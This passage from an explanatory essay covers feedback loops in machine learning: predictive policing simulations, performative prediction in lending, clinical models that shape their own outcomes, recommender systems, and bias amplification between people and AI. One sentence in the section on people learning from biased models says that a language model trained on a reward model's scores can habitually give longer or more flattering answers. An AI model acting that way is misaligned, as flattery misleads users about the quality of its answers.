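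x · λ_A · (1 − x) to (1 − x) · λ_B · x,

where λ_A and λ_B are the true crime rates. The patrol shares cancel, leaving λ_A to λ_B. (The police could instead keep every record and give it a weight inversely proportional to the chance of a patrol.)

The police can make this repair without access to the software, because they only need to filter the data they feed into it. The researchers ran a year-long simulation of PredPol 300 times. Without filtering, the predictions varied wildly between runs and did not settle at the correct shares. With filtering, they fluctuated around the correct shares. Some of this noise arises because the method discards many incidents, 82 of the 100 in the example above. The method also needs some patrols in every area, because filtering cannot restore incidents from a place that nobody visits.

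The repair assumes that an area's recorded rates track its true crime rate. It corrects for how often officers visit an area, but not for what they record there. If officers in A recorded twice as many incidents per visit as officers in B for the same amount of crime, the repaired urn would eventually send 67% of patrols to A instead of 50%. Ensign and colleagues acknowledge that their solution might fail if this assumption doesn't hold.

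Field evidence gives reason to doubt it. Isaac describes research on New York, where police in the 1990s shifted enforcement against public marijuana possession from transit and tourist areas towards public housing. Arrests for public possession rose from 1,851 in 1994 to 39,212 in 2003, and those by the housing police rose from none to 3,769. Such a large increase almost certainly reflects the change in strategy much more than a change in drug use. Reports can also change for other reasons. Isaac cites a Milwaukee study estimating that minority neighbourhoods made 22,200 fewer emergency calls after police officers beat Frank Jude.

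### Simulations of whole cities

The EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (2022), in *Bias in Algorithms*, ran two simulations of a fictional city to find which conditions produce a runaway feedback loop. It assumed that a police visit made a crime five times as likely to be detected and that the police recorded about a third of all crime.

The first simulation had two districts with equal crime and no reports from residents. Patrols started with a 20:80 split. When the police allocated patrols in proportion to recorded crime, the split stayed at 20:80, much like the proportions in an urn after many draws. When they used naive Bayes, a simple machine-learning classifier, the second district had all the patrols after about 40 weeks. Starting from an even split, the classifier eventually sent all patrols to the first district in five of ten runs and to the second in the other five, though one run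 took more than 400 weeks. The agency concludes that machine learning can amplify random differences in the records.

Differences in how much crime residents reported, or in how easily police could see it, sometimes sent most patrols to the district with less crime. This could happen when two districts had nearly equal crime but residents of the one with slightly less reported more than twice as large a share of it. Without any reports, it could also happen if crime in that district was easier for patrols to see, as street crime is easier to see than fraud.

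The second simulation used the earthquake model in 25 neighbourhoods that had equal amounts of actual crime, but the historical records showed 50% more crime in five of them. Patrols concentrated on a fixed number of top-ranked neighbourhoods. After a simulated year, the estimates for those five had risen and those for the others had fallen. When the agency started from accurate records of unequal crime, the model still came to overestimate crime in the top-ranked neighbourhoods.

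Some of this may come from the patrol rule rather than the prediction. Semsar and colleagues raise this objection to a similar simulation based on the English county of Kent. If a force can patrol only ten places, it must leave the rest unpatrolled even when the model ranks them all equally. The EU agency also stresses that its simulations are fully automated, whereas real police officers can question a prediction before acting on it.

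Semsar and colleagues used real crime records from Baltimore, a largely segregated city whose police began using predictive software around 2018. They compared PredPol with two versions of ordinary hotspot mapping, which places a smooth bump on the map at each past crime and adds the bumps up. One version used the past month of records, and the other went back a year or more. For 300 simulated days starting on 1 January 2019, each system allocated 40 or 400 officers. An officer had a 50% chance of detecting a crime in the same neighbourhood, so two officers together had a 75% chance. Only detected crimes, or detected and reported ones, entered the next day's data.

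The researchers varied the number of officers, whether residents reported crimes, and whether the data covered all crime or only aggravated assault. That made eight settings, each of which they ran 20 times. The table shows the number of settings in which a measure of inequality tended to grow over the 300 days:

| Measure | PredPol | One-month map | Long-history map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inequality between neighbourhoods | 8 | 6 | 3 |
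| Gap in police share between Black and White neighbourhoods | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| The same gap, relative to crime | 6 | 4 | 6 |

The loop therefore did not always increase the racial gap, and its effect differed between models. PredPol had the smallest average gap in police share in five of the eight settings and was the most accurate on average in seven. But inequality grew more often under PredPol than under the other two models, so it might do worse than them over a longer period.

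When a racial gap narrowed, it did so because patrols were moving away from the group of neighbourhoods that initially received more of them. Semsar and colleagues suspect that in a longer simulation, the gap would close and then widen in the opposite direction. They contrast this with the steady amplification in the urn model, where crime rates never change. In Baltimore, the real pattern of crime shifted during the year, and reported crimes could draw patrols to new places.

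The direction of the bias also depended on which crimes the data included. With only aggravated assaults, PredPol increasingly directed patrols to Black neighbourhoods, but with all crimes it mostly shifted them towards White ones, so the Oakland result may not hold in every city. The simulation also treats police records as a complete list of crimes. If those records overstate crime in Black neighbourhoods, the measure of police relative to crime will be too low there. The simulation gives every neighbourhood the same reporting rate and assumes that patrols don't change the outcome itself by preventing crime.

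### The Los Angeles field trial

A field trial can show what officers do with the predictions. *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018) analysed arrests from a randomised trial in three divisions of the Los Angeles police between November 2011 and January 2013. Brantingham and Mohler had helped develop the prediction algorithm.

Each day, officers received a map with 20 target boxes, each 500 feet square, to patrol when they had time. The researchers chose at random whether the day's boxes came from the algorithm or from a police analyst, and the officers did not know which. The algorithm forecast burglary, car theft and theft from vehicles.

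Across the three divisions as a whole, the ethnic mix of the people arrested did not differ significantly between the two kinds of day (p = 0.70). Total arrests did not differ significantly either. Inside the target boxes, though, arrests roughly doubled. Adding up the three divisions, after the researchers' adjustment for unequal numbers of days, gives:

| Arrests inside the boxes | Analyst's boxes | Algorithm's boxes |
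|---|---|---|
| Black | 82 (49%) | 182 (56%) |
| Latino | 67 (40%) | 112 (34%) |
| White | 20 (12%) | 32 (10%) |

The difference in ethnic mix was not significant here either (p = 0.40). The algorithm's boxes also had more reported crime. Arrests per reported crime were about the same in two divisions and lower in the algorithm's boxes in the third (8.5% compared with 14.9%). Brantingham and colleagues therefore attribute the extra arrests to more accurate forecasts.

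The trial could have detected a large, immediate change in who the police arrested when they used the algorithm's map instead of the analyst's, but it was less suited to detecting a moderate one. Only about 6% of arrests on algorithm days happened inside the boxes, so even a considerable change there would hardly affect the division-wide figures. In Southwest, the division with the most arrests in boxes, Black people accounted for 70% of arrests in the analyst's boxes and 76% in the algorithm's. There were so few arrests in the boxes that the difference would have had to be about ten percentage points to be statistically significant.

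The trial also compared the algorithm's targeting with an analyst's, so it would show no difference if both sent too many patrols to the same neighbourhoods. Brantingham and colleagues say they cannot tell from their analysis whether arrests in general are biased. They had no data on stops and searches that did not end in arrest, and only about 1.6% of the Los Angeles police's contacts with the public end in arrest.

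The trial was even less able to detect a feedback loop. The algorithm used crimes reported by the public, not arrests, so its inputs largely excluded the incidents discovered by police, which drive the loop in the urn model. The two maps also alternated in the same divisions, so any distortion that built up in the crime records would have been available to the analyst as well as the algorithm, and could have affected days when either map was used. No division took part for more than 239 days, and Semsar and colleagues point out that the trial did not examine where patrols would concentrate after long use of the algorithm.

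The Los Angeles result is therefore compatible with the Oakland simulations, which concern a different kind of crime data and a longer process. It is evidence that one system, using reported property crime, did not greatly change the ethnic mix of arrests compared with an analyst's judgement. Brantingham and colleagues acknowledge that pessimism may be warranted for a system that uses data on arrests, or on crimes that officers have discretion over. The Markup reports that the companies that make such systems have not publicly released their raw data, so outsiders have had little chance to check the systems in use.

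## When a prediction changes the outcome it predicts

Police patrols affect which crimes enter the record. A prediction can also change the outcome itself before anyone records it. Pagan and colleagues call this an outcome loop.

A self-fulfilling prediction makes the predicted outcome more likely. If a video site predicts that a visitor will like a video, it displays the video prominently, and the visitor is then more likely to watch it. A self-defeating prediction makes the predicted outcome less likely, as when a navigation app predicts light traffic on a road and drivers switch to that road and fill it. Sometimes people make a prediction in order to prevent the outcome. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste et al., 2026) describes American school districts that predict which students are unlikely to graduate so that they can help those students. Each student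 who graduates because of that help makes the model look less accurate.

### Whether a public forecast can come true

In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that accurate economic forecasting was impossible, because an authoritative forecast changes the economic activity it describes. *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) recounts the reply that Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, gave in 1954. Let R(ŷ) be the outcome after the forecast ŷ is published, with both numbers between 0 and 1. The forecast comes true if R(ŷ) = ŷ. The outcome cannot be below a forecast of 0 or above a forecast of 1, so if R has no jumps, at least one forecast from 0 to 1 must come true.

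Suppose some voters rally to whichever candidate seems to be losing. A published forecast of 50% for one candidate leads to a result of 57.5%, and a forecast of 60% leads to 52.5%. If the relation is a straight line, a forecast of 55% comes true.

The argument proves that such a forecast exists, but it doesn't explain how to find it or whether publishing it would do any good.

### A lender that keeps retraining

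Suppose a lender predicts the default risk θ of a group of similar borrowers and charges them more interest the higher θ is. Higher interest makes the loan harder to repay, so the true default risk is

0.1 + 0.5θ.

Before the lender had a model, it charged everyone its lowest rate and 10% of borrowers defaulted. The first model therefore predicts 10%. The lender then trains each new model on the defaults that occurred under the previous one:

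| Model | Predicted default risk | Actual default rate |
|---|---|---|
| First | 10% | 15% |
| Second | 15% | 17.5% |
| Third | 17.5% | 18.75% |
| Fourth | 18.75% | 19.4% |
| Long run | 20% | 20% |

Each model underestimates the risk, and each retraining halves the error. The prediction approaches 0.2, where it is exactly right, since 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.2. The model appears to the lender to be steadily improving, but the default rate has doubled from 10% to 20%, entirely because of the interest the lender charges.

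### Stable models and optimal models

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, gave machine learning a general framework for such cases. Performative prediction is prediction that changes the distribution of the outcome it predicts. Ordinary training assumes a fixed distribution of cases, but here the distribution depends on the model. Write D(θ) for the distribution that results when people use a model with parameters θ. The performative risk is the model's average loss on the data it brings about:

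PR(θ) = average of ℓ(z; θ) over cases z drawn from D(θ).

Repeated retraining finds the model with the lowest loss on the data that the previous model produced:

θₜ₊₁ = the θ that minimises the average of ℓ(z; θ) over D(θₜ).

A model is performatively stable if retraining on the data it produces returns the same model. It is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk, with each model judged on the data it would produce. The lender's 20% model is stable.

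Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges to a single stable model if

ε < γ/β.

The three symbols have the following meanings:

- **ε, the sensitivity,** limits how far the data move when the model changes. The researchers measure the distance between two distributions by the least work needed to turn one into the other, as if moving piles of earth. If the lender raises θ by 0.1, another 5 in 100 borrowers default, so ε is 0.5.
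- **γ, the strong convexity,** is the minimum curvature of the loss. The higher it is, the more steeply the loss rises as the parameters move away from the best ones.
- **β, the smoothness,** limits how quickly the slope of the loss changes when the parameters or the data change.

For the squared error (y − θ)², where y is 1 for a default and 0 for a repayment, γ and β are both 2. The condition becomes 0.5 < 1, so retraining converges. By the same theorem, each round multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ. For the lender this is 0.5, which matches the halving in the table.

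Without the condition, retraining may never converge. In one example from Perdomo and colleagues, the outcome always happens if its predicted probability is below one half and never happens otherwise. Something similar could happen with a navigation app if every driver took a road whenever the app predicted that it would probably be clear. Retraining would then alternate between predicting a jam and predicting a clear road, and no model would be stable. Perdomo and colleagues also construct examples where retraining fails to converge because the loss lacks strong convexity or smoothness, so convergence is not guaranteed if any of the theorem's assumptions is missing.

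### Why the stable model is not the best one

The lender's performative risk under squared error is

PR(θ) = (0.1 + 0.5θ)(1 − θ)² + (0.9 − 0.5θ)θ² = 0.1 + 0.3θ.

At the stable prediction of 20%, the expected squared error is 0.16. If the lender predicted 0% and charged the lowest rate, the error would be 0.10, even though 10% of borrowers would still default and the prediction would be wrong by ten percentage points. The error falls because it includes the unpredictable part of the outcome, p(1 − p), where p is the true default risk. This part drops from 0.16 to 0.09 when defaults fall from 20% to 10%, and the wrong prediction adds only 0.1² = 0.01. Predicting 0% is therefore more accurate by this measure and less harmful to borrowers.

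The lender can't discover this from the data it has. Among borrowers who pay the interest set by the stable model, 20% default, so a prediction of 0% would have a squared error of 0.20, compared with 0.16 for the stable model. The error falls to 0.10 only after the lender adopts the new prediction and lowers its rates. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner use "learning" for reducing error in the usual way and "steering" for reducing it by changing the data. They compare stable models to echo chambers, because the data such a model produces never contradict it.

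Perdomo and colleagues prove that a stable model and an optimal one are at most 2Lε/γ apart, where L limits how fast the loss changes with the data. For the lender, L is 1, so the bound is 0.5. The actual gap is 0.2, and it doubles the default rate. The guarantee is therefore useful mainly when people react weakly to predictions.

*Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) instead searches for the optimal model directly. It identifies conditions under which the performative risk is convex, so that a search can improve the model step by step without getting stuck in a local minimum. Kehrenberg and colleagues explain why this is usually harder than finding a stable model. A developer can check stability with data from one model, but checking optimality requires knowing how people would respond to every other model. To find out, the lender would have to charge some borrowers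 less than its current model recommends.

The most accurate model can also be the most harmful. In a variant where the true default risk is 0.1 + 0.9θ, a prediction of 100% would make every borrower default, so its squared error would be zero. A lender that wants fewer defaults has to include them in the objective, because optimising accuracy does not reliably reduce them.

### What calibration leaves out

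A model is calibrated if outcomes occur as often as it predicts. For example, among borrowers with a predicted default risk of 20%, 20% should default. Calibration is a standard requirement for a probability forecast. In the lending example, only the 20% model meets it. Predicting 0% fails because 10% of borrowers default when that prediction is used.

Calibration compares a prediction with what happened at the interest rate set using that prediction. It doesn't measure what would have happened at another rate. An auditor who saw only the latest loans would find nothing wrong, and requiring the lender to be calibrated would rule out the predictions that lead to fewer defaults.

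Perdomo (2025) proves in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* that a developer can always find accurate predictions efficiently, no matter how the predictions affect the outcomes. "Accurate" here means that predictions match outcomes on average, both overall and in each of a chosen list of tests, such as one for every age group. The result holds even if outcomes jump suddenly as the prediction changes, a case that the 1954 argument and the retraining theorem do not cover.

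The proof relies on algorithms designed for an opponent. In each round the algorithm announces a prediction rule, and an opponent who knows the prediction chooses the outcome. The algorithm uses its past errors to choose the next rule, so that the average error in every test shrinks towards zero whatever the opponent does. A population that reacts to predictions cannot do worse than such an opponent, so the guarantee still holds. After n rounds, the developer keeps all n rules and picks one at random for each new case. The error shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n, much as in ordinary learning. (The result covers predictions that change outcomes, but not those that lead people to change their recorded features, as when an applicant closes a credit card to look safer.)

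Perdomo then shows that such predictions can be nearly worthless. Suppose an event's probability is one percentage point higher than predicted if the prediction is 50% or lower, and one point lower if the prediction is above 50%. No single prediction is exactly right, but a predictor that alternates at random between 50% and very slightly more is right on average and passes all the tests to within any chosen tolerance. However, it makes the event happen about half the time, and its squared error is about 0.25, the highest that any prediction produces here. Predicting 0% or 100% would make the outcome almost certain and have a squared error of only 0.01.

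This answers Morgenstern's objection that accurate forecasts are impossible, but it gives no reason to prefer the forecast that comes true. The desirable alternative depends on the event. If the event is a bank failure, a prediction of 0% is clearly better than one of 100%, although both have the same error.

### How a spurious correlation becomes true

A lender can turn a coincidence into a lasting difference between two groups of people. Suppose it charges a standard rate if a borrower's predicted default risk is below 15% and a high rate otherwise. In each of two towns, Ashby and Barton, an average of 10% of borrowers default at the standard rate and 20% at the high rate. In the lender's first records, when everyone paid the standard rate, 5 of 50 borrowers in Ashby defaulted and, by bad luck, 10 of 50 in Barton.

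The model predicts a default risk of 10% for Ashby and 20% for Barton, so the lender charges borrowers in Barton the high rate. After 10,000 new loans in each town, about 1,000 have defaulted in Ashby and 2,000 in Barton. More data would usually remove a difference that began as a coincidence, but here it reinforces the difference. The next model learns the same difference, which also appears in held-out data, and its predictions are calibrated in both towns.

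In a causal diagram, arrows now run from the town to the prediction to the interest rate to default. The correlation is no longer spurious in the causal sense, because moving from Ashby to Barton would raise a borrower's risk of default. But it exists only because the lender acts on it, and would disappear if the lender charged both towns the same rate.

Adjusting for the interest rate would not expose the problem, because under the model everyone in Barton pays the high rate and everyone in Ashby pays the standard one. As with the hospitals and the scanner mark, this leaves nothing to compare. The problem is also harder to notice than when a lender refuses a whole postcode. That lender knows it has no recent repayments from there, whereas the lender in Barton has thousands of recent loans that support its model.

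The threshold makes the difference permanent. If interest rose gradually, so that default risk was 0.1 + 0.5θ in both towns, the first model would produce default rates of 15% in Ashby and 20% in Barton. After another retraining they would be 17.5% and 20%. The false difference would become partly true and then fade, but only because Ashby's default rate would rise to Barton's. With a threshold, a tiny change in the prediction can cause a large change in the outcome, so no finite ε describes the response and the convergence theorem does not apply. Predictions of 10% and 20% are then both stable, and the first records determine which one a town gets. Perdomo notes that such thresholds are common, for example when school counsellors give extra attention to students whose predicted chance of success is below a fixed level.

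### Predictions that lead doctors to withhold treatment

Doctors sometimes use a poor prognosis as a reason not to treat. In small cell lung cancer, for example, prognostic scores such as the Manchester score help them avoid burdening patients with treatment they expect to be futile. In *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025) show how a model used this way can harm patients and still do well in tests after hospitals adopt it.

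In the paper's main example, a hospital wants to give less radiotherapy to patients with end-stage cancer because of its side effects. It decides to give radiotherapy only to patients with the best chance of surviving six months, as predicted by a model from how fast the tumour is growing. Patients with fast-growing tumours tend to die sooner, but their tumours also respond better to radiotherapy. The hospital therefore withholds the treatment from the patients who would benefit from it.

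To illustrate this with numbers, suppose half of the patients have each type of tumour and survive six months at these rates:

| Tumour | With radiotherapy | Without radiotherapy |
|---|---|---|
| Slow-growing | 60% | 60% |
| Fast-growing | 40% | 20% |

When the hospital treated everyone, 50% of its patients survived. After it adopts the model, survival stays at 60% for those with slow-growing tumours and falls to 20% for the others, so only 40% survive overall. The model's AUC for ranking survivors above patients who died (with ties counting half) improves from 0.60 to 0.71 because withholding treatment has made the outcomes of the two tumour groups more different.

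A model's AUC can likewise fall because the model is helping. If doctors use predicted risk to choose whom to treat against heart attacks, and the treatment works, high-risk patients will have fewer heart attacks and become harder to distinguish from low-risk ones. Someone who judged the model only by its AUC might withdraw it. With van Amsterdam and colleagues' assumptions, a change in AUC has these meanings:

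| Use of the model | Earlier practice | AUC rose | AUC fell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat patients with a good prognosis | Treat everyone | Harmful | Beneficial |
| Treat patients with a good prognosis | Treat no one | Beneficial | Harmful |
| Treat patients at high risk | Treat everyone | Beneficial | Harmful |
| Treat patients at high risk | Treat no one | Harmful | Beneficial |

The table applies only when there are just two groups of patients, their proportions stay the same, and doctors previously treated either everyone or no one. Under these conditions, the model changes the treatment of only one group, so a change in the gap between the groups shows whether that group is doing better or worse. Van Amsterdam and colleagues offer the table as a way to look for harm after a hospital has adopted a model without proper testing, and do not recommend it for evaluating new models.

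They also ran numerical experiments in which they varied the effects of the patient's group and the treatment. The AUC of some harmful models stayed the same or rose even when treatment effects were not extreme, and in some settings it rose by more than 0.1. These experiments used no patient data, so they cannot show how often hospitals use such models.

They also show that if a model is calibrated both on the old records and after doctors start using it, then either it changed nobody's treatment or the treatment made no difference to the patients concerned. A model that improves decisions should therefore lose its calibration. In the radiotherapy example, the model predicted 40% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours, but only 20% survived. This mismatch is a warning, but retraining removes it. The retrained model predicts 20%, is calibrated on the new records, and still directs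 treatment away from the same patients.

### Clinical models retrained on their own effects

Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues (2025) describe a hypothetical hospital in *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models*. The hospital offers ECMO, a treatment in which a machine adds oxygen to the blood outside the body, only to patients with at least a 10% predicted chance of survival. A model trained on records from 2015 to 2020 predicts 9% for patients with severe lung failure who have had a stem-cell transplant, so the hospital doesn't offer them ECMO, and they die. The model retrained on the next five years of records predicts 0% for such patients. Even if ECMO has improved enough to save some of them, the hospital will have no data that show it.

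The same researchers give an example of a self-defeating prediction. A model predicts that a patient with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, will develop low blood pressure within six hours. Doctors give fluids and hydrocortisone, and the patient's blood pressure stays normal. The model appears to have overestimated the risk. If developers retrain it on these outcomes without accounting for treatment, it may predict a low risk for similar patients, as the pneumonia models did for patients with asthma.

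A prediction can also affect a diagnosis that later serves as a label. *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare* (Adam, Chang and colleagues, 2020) examines how models degrade when clinicians act on imperfect predictions and so change the distribution of outcomes in future data. Suppose a model flags 170 patients for an infection that only 80 of them have. If doctors accept the flag for those 80 and for half of the other 90, the record will show 125 infections. Only 47% of the flags were right, but an evaluation based on the record would count 74% as right. A new model trained on this record would learn to repeat the mistakes.

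Sometimes a prediction affects how an outcome comes about without changing the outcome. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* calls these prophecies "operative" and those that change the outcome "transformative". Suppose two patients have a poor prognosis, and doctors withdraw life support from both. One would have died anyway, while the other would have recovered. Both predictions of death are recorded as correct, and the record doesn't show which patient would have recovered. The doctors therefore learn little from either case about whether the prognosis was right.

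*Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests giving less weight in training to outcomes that earlier predictions influenced. It also points to patients whom doctors treated despite a poor prediction, because their outcomes show what treatment can achieve. These cases could help if the hospital records why doctors disregarded the prediction. Otherwise they could mislead, since doctors may have treated those patients because they looked stronger than their records indicated.

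### How strong the effects are in practice

Strong effects are mathematically possible, but much of the supporting evidence is simulated or hypothetical. In their only experiment, Perdomo and colleagues used real credit records but simulated how applicants would change features, such as their number of open credit lines, to look safer. They chose how strongly applicants responded and assumed that the changes did not affect whether anyone repaid, so the experiment concerns gaming the model, not self-fulfilling predictions. Van Amsterdam and colleagues generated their data from equations, and the ECMO case described by Balcarcel and colleagues is hypothetical.

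Examples from practice mostly establish that a mechanism is plausible. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025), a review of 84 works, contrasts models that predict death, which can lead doctors to withdraw treatment, with models that predict readmission to hospital, which can lead to follow-up care that prevents it. These examples show the direction of an effect but not its size. Balcarcel and colleagues report that hospitals have put few of the many published intensive care models into use, so there have also been few opportunities to measure the effect there.

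The harm depends on how strongly the lender's interest rates affect defaults. If the effect were a tenth of what we assumed, so that the true default risk was 0.1 + 0.05θ, retraining would raise the default rate from 10% to about 10.5% instead of 20%. The model would end up perfectly calibrated in both cases, so we could not tell from calibration which case involved more harm.

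## When a system is trained on responses to its own output

A lender's model affects defaults only indirectly, through the interest rate. A recommender system, which chooses items from a large catalogue to show each person, is trained on clicks from lists it produced. A generative model, which produces text or images, may be trained on the output of an earlier model. In both cases, one model's output shapes the next model's training data, and it is hard to tell how much of the pattern in that data came from the earlier model.

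### How being shown becomes being popular

A music service ranks its songs, displays the ranking, records the clicks and retrains on them. Suppose two new songs, A and B, are equally appealing, so that 10% of the people who notice each song click on it. With no data yet, the service puts A first by chance. Each day 1,000 people open the list. All of them notice the first song and half notice the second, so A gets 100 clicks a day and B gets 50. A model that ranks songs by clicks keeps A on top, and after 30 days A leads by 3,000 clicks to 1,500.

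Song B could be the better song. If 15% of the people who noticed it clicked, it would get 75 clicks a day and stay in second place. More than 20% would have to click for it to overtake A. Dividing clicks by the number of times the service displayed each song doesn't help, because it displayed both 1,000 times a day. The service would need to know how many people noticed each one.

*How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt, 2017) describes the problem as confounding. A person's tastes affect both what the system recommends, through their past clicks, and what they click on now. Their clicks therefore reflect both their tastes and the recommendations. This is also true of held-out clicks, so testing on them favours algorithms similar to the one running when the clicks were recorded. For example, many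 researchers test new methods on data from MovieLens, a site that recommends films by collaborative filtering (finding patterns in what many users liked). Chaney and colleagues expect collaborative filtering methods to do well on this data.

Pagan and colleagues point out that how long a person looks at an item depends on what the system suggested earlier. A recommender that uses viewing time as a feature therefore changes its own input even if the person's interests stay the same.

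### Simulated users

Chaney and colleagues simulated 100 users with fixed tastes. Ten new items appeared in every round, and each user chose one item she hadn't chosen before. She multiplied the value she expected from each item by n^(−0.8), where n was its position in the list, and chose the item with the highest result. An item in second place counted for 57% of its expected value, and one in tenth place for 16%.

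The researchers compared four common types of recommender with a random one and an ideal one that knew every user's true tastes. Over 100 rounds, they trained each recommender either once, at the halfway point, or in every round after the first ten. To measure how alike two users' choices were, they divided the number of items both had chosen by the number at least one had chosen. If two users have each chosen 60 items and share 20 of them, the result is 20/100, or 0.2.

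When the recommenders were trained only once, similar users' choices became slightly more alike than under the ideal recommender, but the difference then faded. With repeated training, every recommender except the random one made users more alike than the ideal one did, and the effect kept growing without making users better off. Ranking by overall popularity had the largest effect on randomly paired users. The losses were uneven, and the users who got the least value from their choices were generally those whose behaviour had moved closest to that of their nearest neighbours.

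The simulation is good at isolating the effect of retraining, because users' tastes and the choice rule were the same in both versions. But users knew on average 98% of an item's value before choosing it, so the recommendations gave them little new information and influenced them mostly through the order of the list. Recommendations could add more value on a real film site, where people often can't judge a film until they've watched it.

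Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019), in *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, let the tastes move too. They simulated one user and 100 items, of which the system showed five at a time. If the user's interest in an item is μ, she clicks on it with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−μ)).

When a user clicks on an item, her interest in it changes by a small amount δ, and when she sees it without clicking, her interest changes by −δ. Each item has its own δ, drawn at random between −0.01 and 0.01. If δ is 0.01, a user with an interest of 1 clicks 73% of the time, so her interest rises by about 0.0046 per display on average. At an interest of −1, it falls by the same amount. Her initial interest or dislike therefore tends to grow as long as the system keeps showing her that item.

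Within 5,000 steps, every system except one that chose items at random had narrowed both its recommendations and the user's strongest interests to five items. A system given the user's exact interests changed them faster than two standard algorithms that learned them from clicks, so better prediction made the narrowing worse. Adding a little random noise to the system with exact information sped up the change further, because the noise helped it find items whose appeal grew quickly, but more noise slowed the change down.

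Even random recommendations changed the user's interests, though more slowly. Jiang and colleagues argue that a system with a fixed catalogue can at best delay this drift, since it must show some items repeatedly. A catalogue that grew in proportion to time stopped the drift for the random system and the two learning algorithms, but not for the two systems given perfect information about the user.

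These results follow from the assumption that displays and clicks reinforce interest. If people got bored with what they saw most, the loop would return their interest to a middle level. The paper shows which rules for how interest changes lead to extremes, but it has no data on which rule describes real users.

### Measurements on real platforms

Observational studies have produced conflicting results. Jiang and colleagues cite a 2014 analysis of MovieLens, which found that both the films recommended to users and the films they engaged with became less diverse over time. They also cite a 2015 study of Facebook, which found that people's own choices contributed more to echo chambers than the algorithm did. Either the algorithm or users' choices could cause narrowing, so click records alone can't show which did.

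Measuring the effect of recommendations requires an estimate of what the same person would have watched without them. In *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2024) approximated this with automated accounts. They took the viewing histories of real Americans from a panel of 87,988 people and selected 125 of these histories, 93 of which included a lot of far-right content. For each history, four accounts watched the same 60 videos, so that YouTube had the same information about all of them. One account then watched the next 60 videos that the real person had watched. The other three picked only from YouTube's recommendations. One always took the top sidebar video, another a random sidebar video, and the third a random homepage video.

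On average, the three accounts that followed recommendations watched less partisan videos than the account that copied the person. The gap was small for people who watched mostly centrist content and largest for the heaviest viewers of far-right content. It didn't change significantly over the 60 videos, which is evidence against recommendations gradually leading viewers to more extreme material. A separate comparison found no consistent effect on the popularity of the videos watched.

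The researchers also tested how long YouTube keeps recommending far-right videos after a viewer loses interest. Accounts watched 30 such videos and then switched to moderate ones. After about 30 moderate videos, far-right videos had almost disappeared from the sidebar, but a few still appeared on the homepage after 90.

This is the best evidence here on how strongly a real recommender influences viewers, and it contradicts the popular claim that YouTube's algorithm leads ordinary viewers to extremism. It covers only desktop viewing after YouTube changed its algorithm in 2019. The accounts also compressed several months of viewing into two or three days.

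The experiment is less informative about the feedback loop itself. It changed what a few accounts watched while YouTube's model kept learning from everyone else, so it couldn't show what happens when the model is retrained on a whole platform's clicks. The real viewing histories also came from people who had been seeing recommendations for years. If those recommendations had shaped their tastes, the comparison would count that influence as part of their own preferences.

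Much of the research on remedies leaves out retraining as well. Stoecker, Bayer and Weber (2025), in *Bias Mitigation for AI-Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, searched for methods of reducing bias that researchers had tested over repeated rounds of retraining, or on live users. Of the 347 papers they screened, 24 qualified, and 22 of those concerned recommenders. Fourteen of the 24 used only simulations, seven used only live tests and three used both. More than half measured only performance, such as the share of users who click, which says little about whether a loop is making recommendations less fair. Stoecker and colleagues also cite simulations in which a correction worked at first and failed after many rounds. (A popular item may of course deserve its popularity, in which case a loop that spreads it to more people does some good.)

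### People who learn from a biased model

In the simulation by Jiang and colleagues, the system changed what the user liked. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) tested whether a model can also change how people judge what they see. Glickman and Sharot showed 50 people arrays of 12 faces for half a second and asked whether the faces were on average more sad or more happy. Exactly half of the arrays were more sad, but people answered "more sad" 53% of the time.

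The researchers trained an image network on these 5,000 answers, and it answered "more sad" for 65% of new arrays. Another 50 people first judged arrays without the network and answered "more sad" 49.9% of the time. They then judged arrays with the network, seeing its answer after giving their own and having the chance to change theirs. By the last block of trials, 61% of their initial answers were "more sad".

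The network exaggerated the bias because people's answers were noisy, with only 63% of them correct. When Glickman and Sharot trained the network on correct labels with 3% of them switched to "more sad", its bias was also 3 percentage points. When they used random labels, 53% of which were "more sad", it gave that answer every time. Minimising the average error should produce this result, because if the picture contains no information about the label, always giving the more common answer is right 53% of the time and no other strategy does better. The same thing happens when a reward model scores longer or more flattering answers slightly higher and the language model trained on those scores learns to give such answers habitually.

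People who saw other people's answers instead of the network's showed no significant increase in bias, partly because those answers were less biased and partly because people trusted them less. Participants changed their answer 33% of the time when the network's answer differed from theirs, compared with 11% when another person's did. When the researchers told participants that the network was a person, the bias still grew, but only to 55%.

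A model can improve people's judgement in the same way. In another task, participants estimated what percentage of moving dots were going right. Working with an accurate algorithm reduced their average error from 15.0 to 13.5 percentage points, even though they gave each estimate before seeing the algorithm's. Working with an algorithm that overestimated by about 25 points raised their estimates by about 2 points. The two algorithms had equal influence by the researchers' measure, but participants thought the accurate one had influenced them more.

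The face experiment covers both halves of a loop, from people to model and from model to people. Glickman and Sharot didn't train another network on the last group's answers, so the experiment doesn't show whether the bias would keep growing or level off. The task was also deliberately hard and gave people little to rely on besides the network. But they also found an effect with ordinary generated pictures. When they asked the image generator Stable Diffusion for financial managers, 85% of the pictures showed White men, and people who viewed such pictures became more biased about who was likely to be a financial manager.

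### Fitting a model to its own samples

Glickman and Sharot cite an estimate that 15 billion AI-generated images are circulating online. Developers who collect training data from the internet will pick up some of these images, along with generated text. The worry is model collapse, in which generative models trained repeatedly on generated data lose variety and accuracy.

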